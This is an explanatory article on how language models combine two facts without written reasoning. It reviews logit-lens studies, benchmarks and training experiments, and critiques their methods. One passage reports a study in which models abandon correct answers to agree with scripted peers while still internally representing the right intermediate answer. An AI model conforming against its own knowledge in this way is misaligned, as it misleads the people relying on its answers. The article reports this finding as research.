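Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, propose an explanation based on a small transformer that they trained from scratch. It had eight layers and learned facts about invented symbols, so it couldn't have met the answers elsewhere. The researchers divided the facts into two groups. The model learned every fact on its own, but its two-hop training questions combined only facts from group A. They then tested it on new combinations:

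| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| group A | group A | perfect accuracy after long training |
| group B | group A | marked improvement, later in training |
| group A | group B | close to chance |
| group B | group B | close to chance |

The model could answer a two-hop question only if it had used the second fact in a two-hop question before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers do. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they were never trained to do for facts in group B. When the researchers had the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that the same weights could do both lookups, the model succeeded on all four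 types.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes a similar failure at a larger scale, with 100,000 individuals and questions about facts such as the birthday of a person's friend. The models in this 2026 study could identify a held-out individual's friend and recall the friend's birthday, but still failed to combine the two facts. It's uncertain how far such results apply to large models trained on ordinary text, where facts appear in many different contexts. But they show that a model can pass both one-hop tests and still have no working way to combine those two facts.

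### Which examples to decode

For the lens analysis, Khandelwal and Pavlick use only examples in which Llama 3 3B solved all the hops. They then look separately at those where it got the composition right, since only these can show how a model reaches a correct answer.

They also drop examples in which two of the variables share a first token, because their readouts use only the first token to represent each answer. For example, the intermediate answer "modern" and the final answer "moderno", in Spanish, both start with the token "modern". If that token rises in the ranking, the model could have found the antonym or already translated it. For the Toyota Alphard, the product name, the company and the city of its headquarters all start with "Toyota", so the three curves would be identical.

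The rule removes only exact matches. "Authentic" and "auténtico" start with different tokens, but their rows in the unembedding matrix may still overlap, like those of "France" and "Paris" in the toy example. The rule also leaves the problem that a first token can stand for several answers. "John" could be John Boyne or many other authors. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is "194", which identifies only the decade. (Names of several tokens can also lead a researcher to miss an intermediate answer altogether.)

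Finally, each task needs at least ten examples in which the model solved all the hops and the composition. A single first-place ranking can raise the average reciprocal rank by at most 0.1 with ten examples, but by up to 0.25 with four, which could look like a pattern. Six of the 18 tasks fell below this minimum for Llama 3 3B, and the researchers report them separately.

This selection could affect the overall results. The study keeps the birth years of film directors and book authors but drops those of musicians, although the three tasks look similar. It also drops both university tasks and the spelling task. The 12 remaining tasks are those that a 3-billion-parameter model can do at least occasionally, so the mix of routes among them may not match the mix in a larger model that can do all 18.

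### Shortcuts and how to exclude them

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. For example, the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" has the intermediate answer 1984 and the final answer the United States. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention her with the United States, so the model could answer from that association. It could also guess from the mention of the Summer Olympics alone, because the United States has hosted them more often than any other country.

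A researcher can exclude learned associations by searching the training text for the subject and the final answer and dropping questions where the two occur together. This is possible for OLMo 2 because its developer, Ai2, publishes the training data. Meta doesn't publish the data for Llama 3, so a researcher would have to search public web text and assume that it is similar. Neither search is conclusive, because the same connection may appear in other words or another language. The researcher can detect guessing by removing Johansson from the question and checking whether the model still answers "the United States".

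Another approach is to write questions that connect unrelated subjects. Greenblatt does this with numbers in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and the 1937 winner was Roger Martin du Gard. Little text is likely to mention both rubidium and Martin du Gard. Greenblatt also designed the question types so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time, and applied the same principle to intermediate answers. He avoided phrases that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" appears so often with Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

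The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) got 17%, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) got 46%. With the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler, Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 60%. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. A lens study with such prompts would have to decode the filler positions too, since the intermediate answer could form there.

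The Gemini score is less certain than the others because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it, and estimated that there was a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the score.

Even a capable model can have a large gap between its accuracy on single hops and on combined questions. In this set, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly but scored below Opus 4's 31% on the combined questions, a gap of more than 68 percentage points. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt used only question types that he expected to involve better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

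The strictest way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* did. When its models failed to combine two invented facts, they gave the right answers no more probability than random answers from the test set. But invented facts may exaggerate this difficulty, because a model learns them from a narrow set of texts in a short period of fine-tuning and may store them in a form that is harder to combine than facts from ordinary training.

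How much filtering a study needs depends on its question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can combine facts has to exclude shortcuts. Khandelwal and Pavlick ask which route a model takes, so they can keep questions that allow a direct route. Apart from leaving out sites in capital cities, they describe no filter for subjects and answers that occur together in text. When the lens shows no director before a birth year, the model may have learned the year together with the film. Stricter filtering would make that less likely but would leave fewer correct answers to decode. If GPT-4 gets fewer than one in ten such questions right, a 3-billion-parameter model might not solve even ten examples per task.

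## How to measure whether the intermediate answer appears

For a single question, a researcher can check the grid of lens readouts for "France". A study of thousands of questions needs a rule that reduces each grid to a number. Khandelwal and Pavlick first plot how high each variable ranks at each layer, and they call the resulting set of curves a processing signature. They then take the highest point on the intermediate answer's curve as the intermediate score, which is their measure of how compositionally the model handled the question.

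### From a grid to a score

The method extends that of Merullo and colleagues, who decoded only the last position of one-hop questions. For each two-hop question, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the solved examples and the new input. Save the residual-stream vector at every layer for every position in the query, from the first token of the input to the last token before the answer. For the song "Heartbreak Hotel" there are seven positions: "Heart", "break", "Hotel", a line break, "A", a colon and a space.
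2. Decode each vector with the logit lens.
3. In each readout, find the rank of the first token of $x$, $f(x)$ and $g(f(x))$, and of $g(x)$ if the task allows a second order. Convert each rank to a reciprocal rank.
4. At each layer, keep the best reciprocal rank that each variable reaches at any position. Plotted against the layers, these values form the processing signature.
5. Take the highest point on the curve for $f(x)$ or $g(x)$, whichever is higher. This is the intermediate score.

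If $r_{\ell,p}(z)$ is the rank of variable $z$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, then

$$\text{signature}_\ell(z) = \max_p \frac{1}{r_{\ell,p}(z)}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_{\ell}\ \max_{z \in \{f(x),\,g(x)\}} \text{signature}_\ell(z)$$

Suppose that the model is looking for the birth year of the artist who sang "Heartbreak Hotel", and that the lens gives the following ranks for "Elvis" at four of the 28 layers. (The numbers are invented.)

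| Layer | Heart | break | Hotel | line break | A | colon | space | Best reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90,000 | 41,000 | 300 | 5,200 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 0.003 |
| 14 | 85,000 | 22,000 | 4 | 60 | 900 | 2,100 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 70,000 | 19,000 | 9 | 2 | 35 | 40 | 150 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 60,000 | 25,000 | 400 | 45 | 80 | 120 | 700 | 0.02 |

The last column indicates that the model formed "Elvis", and if no other layer gives a higher score, the intermediate score is 0.5. A researcher who decoded only the final space would have found a best rank of 150, for a score of 0.007, and concluded that the model skipped Elvis. We take the best value over positions because nobody knows in advance where the model will form the intermediate answer.

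However, a signature no longer shows which token position each curve comes from. The curve for "Elvis" might come from the line break and the curve for the birth year from the final space. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that two curves that rise at the same layer can therefore belong to different positions.

Averaging signatures across questions can hide strong signals that appear at different layers. Suppose the intermediate answer ranks first at layer 14 in one question and at layer 18 in another, and ranks far from the top at every other layer. The average of the two curves never exceeds 0.5, but both questions have a score of 1. The scores of individual questions are therefore a better guide.

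### What counts as a high or a low score

Khandelwal and Pavlick treat a score of 0.5 or more as high, which means that the intermediate answer ranked first or second in at least one readout. They treat a score below 0.1 as very low, which means that it ranked eleventh or lower in every readout.

The high category covers two ranks and the very low category covers more than 128,000, so a very low score doesn't rule out some trace of the intermediate answer in the lens's output.

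### What Llama 3 3B shows

In Llama 3 3B, the intermediate answer appears in some tasks but not in others. For example, the English antonym shows up before its Spanish translation, but no director shows up before a birth year. Averaging over all the questions the model answered correctly hides this difference. In the average, the curve for $f(x)$ has a clear peak between the curves for $x$ and $g(f(x))$, which on its own would suggest that the model works compositionally.

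Subject matter can't explain every contrast of this kind. In two of the arithmetic tasks, the model adds a fixed number and doubles the result, but whether the lens picks up an intermediate number depends on whether the fixed number is 10 or 100. Khandelwal and Pavlick relate such differences to the geometry of the model's embeddings.

The main evidence for two routes comes from the scores of individual questions. If most questions had moderate scores, one mechanism that leaves a moderate trace would be enough to explain them. A split into high and low scores would suggest that the model does different things on different questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick found something closer to a split. Of all the examples they scored, 82% were either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and they describe the distribution as apparently bimodal, with one hump at each end. They repeated the analysis on four other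 models with similar results:

| Model | Scores below 0.1 or at least 0.5 | $r^2$ between score and accuracy, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 82% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 81% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 0.14 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 77% | 0.45 |

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the reciprocal scale pushes scores towards the ends. If the best rank of the intermediate answer were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, it would be as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. That distribution would have no peaks and would give no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Yet about 16% of the scores would be at least 0.5 and about 65% would be below 0.1, a total of 81%.

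The differences between the tasks are harder to explain by the choice of scale. Almost all the questions scored high in the antonym-to-Spanish task and low in the film-to-birth-year task. If all the tasks shared a single distribution of ranks, each should have covered the whole range. Only the scores for adding 100 and doubling were spread fairly evenly, so the case for two distinct routes is weakest for that task. Something systematic must differ between the other two tasks. The model may take different routes, or ordinary English words may be easier to read with the lens than directors' names. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

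### Correct and incorrect answers

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared each task's average intermediate score with the model's accuracy on it and found only a weak relationship, with an $r^2$ of 0.22, so differences in one account for about a fifth of the variation in the other. With only 12 tasks, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight if the two were unrelated. The relationship was weaker still in three of the other models and substantial only in OLMo 2 13B. Many individual questions also had correct answers but no sign of an intermediate.

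When the researchers pooled all the questions for which Llama 3 3B knew both hops but got the composition wrong, the peak for $f(x)$ was much less clear than it was for correct answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails because it doesn't form the intermediate answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick think the difference more likely comes from an imbalance in the data. Suppose the intermediate score is 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B, whether or not the model answers correctly. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right in task A and 100 of 1,000 in task B, the average score is 0.82 for correct answers and 0.18 for incorrect ones, only because most of the correct answers come from task A. When the researchers looked at incorrect answers one task at a time, the intermediate answer was often clearly present.

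A model can therefore produce the intermediate answer and still get the question wrong, which fits the earlier evidence that the second hop is harder. So a high score poorly predicts whether a particular answer is correct.

### The best of many readings

The intermediate score is the best of many readouts, so a token could score well by luck, but this would happen much too rarely to explain the high scores. Llama 3 3B has 28 layers, so a query with seven positions gives 196 readouts, each of which ranks about 128,000 tokens. If every rank were equally likely, a given token would have a 10 in 128,000 chance of being in the top ten of one readout, and about a 1.5% chance of being in the top ten of at least one of the 196. Its chance of ranking first or second in at least one would be about 0.3%. These figures assume that the readouts are independent. In practice neighbouring layers give similar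 rankings, which would only make the chances smaller. For tasks with two possible intermediate answers, the chances roughly double.

In practice, a token's possible ranks are far from equally likely. In the arithmetic tasks, the model has to output a number, and Llama 3 has only about a thousand tokens for numbers of up to three digits. If the lens ranked all of them above every other token in the upper layers, but in random order, any given number would have about a 1% chance of being in the top ten of a given readout, whether or not the model had computed it. If the order were reshuffled at each of ten layers, the number's chance of reaching the top ten at least once would be almost 10%.

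A similar problem arises with facts. The ruin Taq-i Kisra is in Iraq but dates from a Persian empire, so "Iran" might well rank highly in the same readouts as "Iraq". A high rank for "Iraq" would then show that the model associates the ruin with the region, but not necessarily that it has identified the country.

The remedy is to compare the result with that for a wrong intermediate answer of the same type. For *Cape Fear*, the researcher would repeat the procedure with another film's director in place of Martin Scorsese, taking the best value over the same layers and positions. Any inflation from taking the maximum, or from a general preference for names, would affect both scores, so only the difference between them would count as evidence that the model had identified Scorsese.

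Khandelwal and Pavlick don't describe a control of this kind. Their low scores for films offer some reassurance that taking the maximum isn't enough to create high scores. Film titles usually have at least as many tokens as single English words, so the director has at least as many chances to reach the top. But this argument doesn't cover the antonym tasks, where the intermediate answer is closely related to the input. "Authentic" could appear after "bogus" just because the two words are associated. A stricter control would be to ask the model to translate "bogus" itself into Spanish and check whether "authentic" ranks just as highly when the task doesn't require it.

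Ni and Zou (2026) use such a control in *Silent Dissent*. In their experiment, a language model answers a two-hop question correctly, and scripted peers then unanimously insist on a wrong answer. They test whether a model that gives in still represents its original intermediate answer, such as Spain when the question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The control for each question is an intermediate answer that appears nowhere in the conversation, taken from another question in the same category. They calculate how often the true intermediate answer is among the top 100 tokens and subtract the same figure for the control. They then average the result over layers fixed in advance instead of picking the best layer, so a single lucky readout has little effect.

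The control turned out to be necessary. In the development data for one model, Qwen3.5 4B, the wrong intermediate answer reached the top 100 in 2 to 5% of cases. A hundred tokens are only 0.04 to 0.08% of the vocabularies of the models in the study, so equally likely ranks would have produced far fewer hits. (Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens here, which adjusts the activation for the average effect of later layers before decoding it, so the logit lens might have given a different rate.)

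The true signal can be much larger than this background. When Gemma 4 E4B answered before any peers had spoken, the true intermediate answer appeared about 80 percentage points more often than the control with either lens. This makes it unlikely that intermediate answers in factual questions are generally an artefact of their type. But the prompts named the steps, as in "the capital of the country where", which may encourage the compositional route.

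Comparing ranks with a control can also reveal signals that a cut-off hides. After the models had conformed to their peers' answers, the logit lens rarely placed the original intermediate answer in the top 100 at the chosen layers, and at most 6 percentage points more often than the control. But when Ni and Zou compared ranks without a threshold, the original still ranked above the control in all four models, though only marginally in Llama 3.1 8B. Ranks this low would add almost nothing to an intermediate score, so film directors might also rank above a control despite their low scores.

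Studies use different thresholds, which makes their results difficult to compare. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts an intermediate answer as present if its first token is in the top 100 at any layer and at either of two positions. A token whose best rank is 50 would pass this test but have an intermediate score of 0.02. A looser threshold also makes false hits more likely. In a model the size of Llama 3 3B, if all ranks were equally likely, a given token would be in the top 100 of at least one of the 56 readouts about 4% of the time.

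No threshold or control can show that the model used the intermediate answer a researcher found. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, reports a case where a decoder identified the country at the last position of a two-hop prompt with 92 to 100% accuracy, but interventions showed that the model did not use it there.

### A study that finds the compositional pattern throughout

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied the second hop in 2024, reach a less mixed conclusion in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 15 two-step tasks. With the logit lens, they found that intermediate answers typically peaked in the middle layers and that the final answer overtook them a few layers later. They take this as evidence that models carry out the steps in sequence, like a chain of thought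 that isn't written out.

The way they presented the tasks doesn't explain the disagreement. Both studies give the model solved examples that contain only inputs and final answers, five in this study and ten in Khandelwal and Pavlick's, and neither names the steps. Nor does the decoding explain it. Yang and Li's group used 500 prompts per task and decoded only the last position, which should make intermediate answers harder to find, because the researchers had fewer places to look. The tasks themselves are the more likely reason:

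| Type of task | Number | Example | Intermediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall, then change the letter case | 5 | fast → slow → Slow | differs from the final answer only in its capital letter |
| pick from a list, then recall | 4 | artistic, captain, bring → artistic → creative | appears in the prompt |
| pick from a list, then change the letters | 2 | spicy, cowardly, hoop → hoop → h | appears in the prompt |
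| recall, then translate | 4 | Cenepa River → Peru → Pérou | appears in neither the prompt nor the reply |

In the six tasks that start from a list, the model can copy the intermediate answer from the prompt, so finding it in the readout is weak evidence of recall. In the five tasks of the first type, the intermediate and final answers are almost the same word, such as "slow" and "Slow". Their rows in the unembedding matrix are probably very similar, so a model that computes "Slow" directly could also raise the score for "slow" in the process. The researchers illustrate their lens results with a task of this type, in which the model names a country's capital in lower case.

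That leaves four tasks that resemble two-hop recall as Khandelwal and Pavlick study it. Two ask for an antonym in French or Spanish, and Khandelwal and Pavlick also found visible intermediate answers for antonyms followed by translation. The other two ask for a landmark's country in French or Spanish. No task combines two encyclopaedic facts, such as who directed a film and when that person was born. Khandelwal and Pavlick found the clearest examples of the direct route in tasks of that kind. The two studies agree where they overlap, and the consistent pattern in the other study may simply reflect which tasks it includes.

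Besides using the lens, Yang and colleagues tried preventing the model from attending to the solved examples from a certain layer upwards, and varied that layer. The model couldn't work out the task if they cut off access at the lowest layers, and gave the final answer as usual if they cut it off near the top. At layers in between, it often gave the intermediate answer, such as "slow" for "fast" when the task was to produce "Slow". This evidence is more direct than a lens readout because the model actually outputs the intermediate answer. It suggests that the model picks up the first step from the examples at lower layers than the second. But it doesn't establish that "slow" forms as a separate step when the model can attend to the examples at every layer.

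They also tested whether the model represents each step in a form that it can reuse. They averaged the last position's activations over 100 two-step prompts and inserted the average into prompts for one of the steps alone, without any solved examples. They then measured how much of the benefit of having examples this restored:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the inserted average} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

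A strength of 1 means the inserted activations helped as much as real examples, and 0 means they didn't help at all. Like the intermediate score, this measure takes the best result over all layers. The researchers report an average of 0.66 over six representative tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Their figures for all 15 tasks in the same model average 0.60.

Strength differed widely between steps, which the average doesn't show. When the models named a landmark's country and then translated it, the first step had a strength of 0.87 to 0.96 in all four models, but the translation step never exceeded 0.02. The activations helped the models name the country but did almost nothing to help them translate it. When translation followed an antonym step instead, its strength was 0.39 to 0.70. The models do translate the country's name, since they answer in French or Spanish, but these results give no evidence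 that they use a general translation step that works on any word.

The researchers acknowledge that their choice of tasks favours the pattern they found in the masking experiment. They deliberately combined clearly different steps, such as recalling a fact and changing its letter case, which probably makes the model pick them up at layers further apart. They expect more similar steps to be harder to separate. The task from film to director to birth year is an example, because both steps recall a fact about the world.

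## Which tasks skip the intermediate answer, and why

Almost every film question has a low intermediate score, while almost every antonym question has a high one. Khandelwal and Pavlick look for the reason in how the model's embeddings relate geometrically to the rows of its unembedding matrix. If adding one fixed vector to the embedding of $x$ gives the unembedding row of $g(f(x))$ for every $x$ in a task, the model could answer by adding that vector to the residual stream, without computing $f(x)$. They expect models to take the direct route on such tasks and the compositional route on the others.

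The idea goes back to work on word embeddings, in which roughly the same shift leads from "man" to "woman" as from "king" to "queen". The MLP output that Merullo and colleagues transplanted in GPT-2 Medium also acted somewhat like a shift, from a country to its capital. That shift covered a single hop, late in the network. The new hypothesis is that one shift can cover two hops, starting from the raw input.

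### How to measure the fit of a shift

For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick represent the input by the average embedding of its tokens, such as "Cape" and "Fear", and the answer by the unembedding row of its first token. On 100 examples, they find the shift $b$ that minimises the squared error

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$$

The solution is the average answer vector minus the average input vector, $b = \bar{y} - \bar{x}$. They add this shift to each of the remaining inputs and calculate the cosine similarity between the result and the vector of the right answer. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average similarity over a task measures how well a shift fits that task.

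A general linear map multiplies the input by a matrix instead, so it can rotate and stretch vectors. The toy comparison below uses two-dimensional vectors, with two examples for fitting and one for testing. In task A, the answer is the input plus (1, 2). In task B, it is the input rotated by a quarter turn.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the input (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Answer for the input (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
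| Fitted shift | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Right answer for the new input (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| Prediction of the shift | (3, 3), cosine 1 | (1, 1), cosine 0.32 |
| Prediction of the linear map | (5, 7), cosine 0.99 | (−1, 2), cosine 1 |

The shift gets task A exactly right and fails on task B. The linear map does the opposite, but its cosine similarity on task A is still 0.99, because cosine similarity ignores length and (5, 7) points in almost the same direction as (3, 3). A map can therefore have a high cosine similarity on a task and still get it wrong.

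In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a linear map has millions of adjustable numbers. It can usually fit 100 examples perfectly and still do badly on the rest. A shift has only one adjustable number per dimension, so it is much less likely to overfit.

### The correlation with the intermediate score

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared the fit of each task with its average intermediate score. The correlation is negative, so the better a shift fits a task, the less the intermediate answer shows up in the lens. In Llama 3 3B, the fit accounts for about two thirds of the variation between the 12 remaining tasks, and four other models gave similar results:

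| Model | $r^2$ with a fixed shift | $r^2$ with a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.63 | 0.50 |

(The correlation in Llama 3 3B falls to 0.30 with a patchscope, another decoder, in place of the logit lens.)

The first version of the study, from October 2025, tested only linear maps and reported an $r^2$ of 0.53 for Llama 3 3B. The May 2026 revision makes the shift its main hypothesis and moves linear maps to an appendix, where they average 0.53 over the five models. The claim that models skip the intermediate answer when the task is "linear" comes from the older version. Because the researchers tried at least two measures and chose the one with the stronger correlation, that correlation may be slightly inflated. They leave open when a shift describes a task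 better than a linear map, and which of the two a model computes.

They also fitted shifts to the single hops in Llama 3 3B. The intermediate score was strongly related to the fit of the second hop ($r^2 = 0.51$) but almost unrelated to the fit of the first ($r^2 = 0.02$).

Twelve tasks are few for a claim about language models in general. Even if the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the $r^2$ of 0.65 would run from about 0.19 to 0.89. But three tasks translate the same antonyms, two end in birth years, two end in capitals, two start from the same kinds of products, and two add a number and double it. That leaves about six families of tasks, and with six independent points a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in 20. Results from the other four models don't help much, because they come from the same tasks.

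### What linear maps can do for a single fact

The hypothesis builds on Hernandez and colleagues (2023), who showed in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that a simple formula can often stand in for a model's recall of a single fact. For a relation such as country to capital, the formula is

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model computes its answer. The matrix $W$ describes how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over a few reference subjects. The vector $b$ is the same for every subject, and the number $\beta$ scales the part that depends on the subject. The researchers measure the formula's faithfulness by how often its top token matches the model's, whether or not that token is correct.

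Faithfulness varies widely between relations. With GPT-J, the formula beat random guessing on most of them. But none of the methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness when mapping a company to its chief executive, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The model presumably recalls these in a way that no linear formula captures. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in OLMo 3 7B, from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital.

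These results give the geometric hypothesis less support than one might expect, because the formula starts from an intermediate layer. By then, early MLPs have already added many facts about the subject to its vector, so the formula may only have to select one of them. Rohweder and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They measured how readily the model associates each answer with its subject after the words "is known for", which don't mention the relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Linearity in the middle of the network therefore seems to depend a lot on what the model has already recalled. Khandelwal and Pavlick instead start from the embeddings, before any layer has recalled anything.

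The two studies also disagree about shifts. Hernandez and colleagues tested a shift on its own as a baseline and it performed poorly, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found that their shifts tracked the intermediate score better than their linear maps did. The studies may disagree because they use different measures. Faithfulness counts a prediction only if it ranks the model's own answer first in the whole vocabulary, while cosine similarity is also high for a prediction that is only close to the right answer.

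### Could a constant guess produce the same pattern?

There is a simpler explanation for the correlation, which follows from the fitting procedure. It is an inference and not a published finding. Because the fitted shift is $\bar{y} - \bar{x}$, its prediction for a new input is

$$x + b = \bar{y} + (x - \bar{x})$$

The first part is the average answer, which is the same for every question. Only the second part depends on the input. The shift also contains no information about which answer belongs to which input. If the years were shuffled among the 100 example films, the average answer and the average input would stay the same, and so would the shift.

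When the answers in a task have similar vectors, their average lies close to all of them, so guessing the average every time gets a high cosine similarity without distinguishing one question from another. For vectors of equal length, the similarity between one answer and the average of many is roughly the square root of the typical similarity between two answers. In an invented example, a typical similarity of 0.5 would give this constant guess a score of about 0.71, while a typical similarity of 0.05 would give it about 0.22. Differences in fit between tasks may therefore reflect how varied the answers are and have little to do with a path from question to answer.

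Birth years are the clearest case. Rohweder and colleagues report that OLMo 3's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". In Llama 3, too, the first token of a year gives only the decade. For directors born between 1880 and 1999, the birth year has only 12 possible first tokens, all three-digit numbers starting with 18 or 19, so the vectors for these tokens are very likely similar.

A shift also seems unlikely to find the right decade. Many films share a decade, but a shift moves two different titles to two different points, so it can't land exactly on the same answer for both. And the average embedding of "Cape" and "Fear" contains information about those two tokens, not about the film. If a shift still fits the film task well, this is most likely because the year tokens resemble one another.

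In the film task, the split also means that the model writes "194" in one forward pass and "2" in the next, and the lens study decodes only the first pass. A model might guess the decade from the title but still need to recall Martin Scorsese to get the last digit. If so, the director's absence from the lens output would be evidence about how the model chooses the decade, but not about how it arrives at 1942.

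The single-hop results are also consistent with the simpler explanation. The fit for the second hop, which ends in the same answers as the full task, predicts the intermediate score almost as well as the full task's fit does, while the fit for the first hop, which ends in the intermediate answers, predicts almost nothing. We would expect this if the variety of the final answers were driving the correlation, provided that the correlation for the second hop is also negative, which we can't tell from $r^2$. The geometric hypothesis gives no obvious reason why an easy second hop should lead a model to skip the first.

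Rohweder and colleagues had an extreme version of the problem. In their first analysis, the linear formula was 100% faithful for the birth years and election years of US presidents. The model's next token was always the space before the year, so the formula and the model agreed on every question without either naming a year. When the space was moved into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% and 79%. Khandelwal and Pavlick also put the space in the prompt, so this error shouldn't affect their lens results, but a milder form of the problem remains if the answers are similar rather than identical.

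The OLMo study also includes the kind of baseline that would help here. The researchers used the constant $b$ without the part of the formula that depends on the subject, and counted how often it gave the right answer:

| Relation | Questions | Full formula | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| country → capital | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| country → largest city | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| athlete → playing position | 24 | 19 | 7 |
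| athlete → sport | 24 | 22 | 6 |

The constant never gave the right city, but it gave the right answer for at least a quarter of the athletes, because there are few sports and positions to choose from. The full formula still did much better on the athletes. A constant guess can therefore inflate a score without accounting for all of it, so researchers need to measure its effect on each task.

Khandelwal and Pavlick report no constant baseline. A simple control would compare each shifted input with the right answer and with another question's answer from the same task. If the shifted "Cape Fear" is no closer to Scorsese's decade than to another director's, the shift contains no useful information about the film. Their two addition tasks would provide another check. Adding 10 and doubling gives nearly the same range of numbers as adding 100 and doubling, so a constant guess should fit both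 about equally well. Yet the lens shows different amounts of the intermediate answer in the two tasks. If the shift fits one task much better than the other, the variety of the answers can't be the whole explanation.

Even if the measure does track variety, that doesn't explain why tasks with similar answers tend to have low intermediate scores. A narrow set of answers may be easier to learn directly, or the lens may happen to read these tasks' intermediate answers poorly.

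The direction of causation is also unsettled. Khandelwal and Pavlick write that the geometry "mediates" the choice of route, but a correlation across tasks can't establish this. They suggest that training determines the geometry, and that a model treats a mapping as a single basic operation if it is well represented in training and composes smaller operations if it isn't. Frequent exposure could then cause both the good fit and the direct route. For single facts, some evidence links exposure to good fit. When Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in OLMo's published training data, relations whose subjects and answers occurred together more often tended to be more faithful (rank correlation 0.46). They call these counts exploratory. A similar count for films and their directors' birth years would help test the link between exposure and the direct route.

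### How the two routes develop during training

A researcher who trains a model from scratch can watch the routes appear. The small transformer of Zhang and colleagues, discussed earlier, learned 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities, with 38,000 facts in group A and 2,000 in group B. It also learned 273,600 two-hop questions that combined facts from group A. Each question has three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. The model should work out the intermediate entity at the first relation and the answer at the second.

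The same network used a direct route early in training and a compositional one later. After about 3,000 training steps, it was still memorising, and the logit lens gave the final answer a substantial probability even though the intermediate entity had not clearly formed. By 100,000 steps, the intermediate entity was clearly visible at the first relation by layer 5 of 8, and the final answer's probability began to rise at the second relation from layer 6. The model could then answer combinations of group A facts that it had not seen in training.

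Zhang and colleagues checked this with activation patching at many points in training. They took a two-hop question and replaced the layer 5 vector at the first relation with one the model had formed for the same entity in a one-hop question. If the model still gave the right answer, it must represent the entity in much the same way in both contexts. Early in training, the replacement mostly failed. It began to work with vectors from group A facts around when the model learned to answer new questions made from that group. Later, it also worked with vectors from group B facts, just as the model improved on questions whose first fact came from group B. Because the replacement's success rate rose together with the model's accuracy on these questions, it is plausible that a consistent representation of the entity allows the model to combine facts.

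In the early stage, the model learned to answer directly even though the facts were random, which makes it very unlikely that a fixed shift linked the questions to their answers. Enough repetition seems to produce a direct route. The convenient geometry in the geometric hypothesis may make such a route easier to learn, but it can't be a general requirement.

The design of this experiment comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They also trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 entities and 200 relations. After about 14,000 steps, their model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of group A facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on new combinations of group B facts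 stayed at zero through two million steps.

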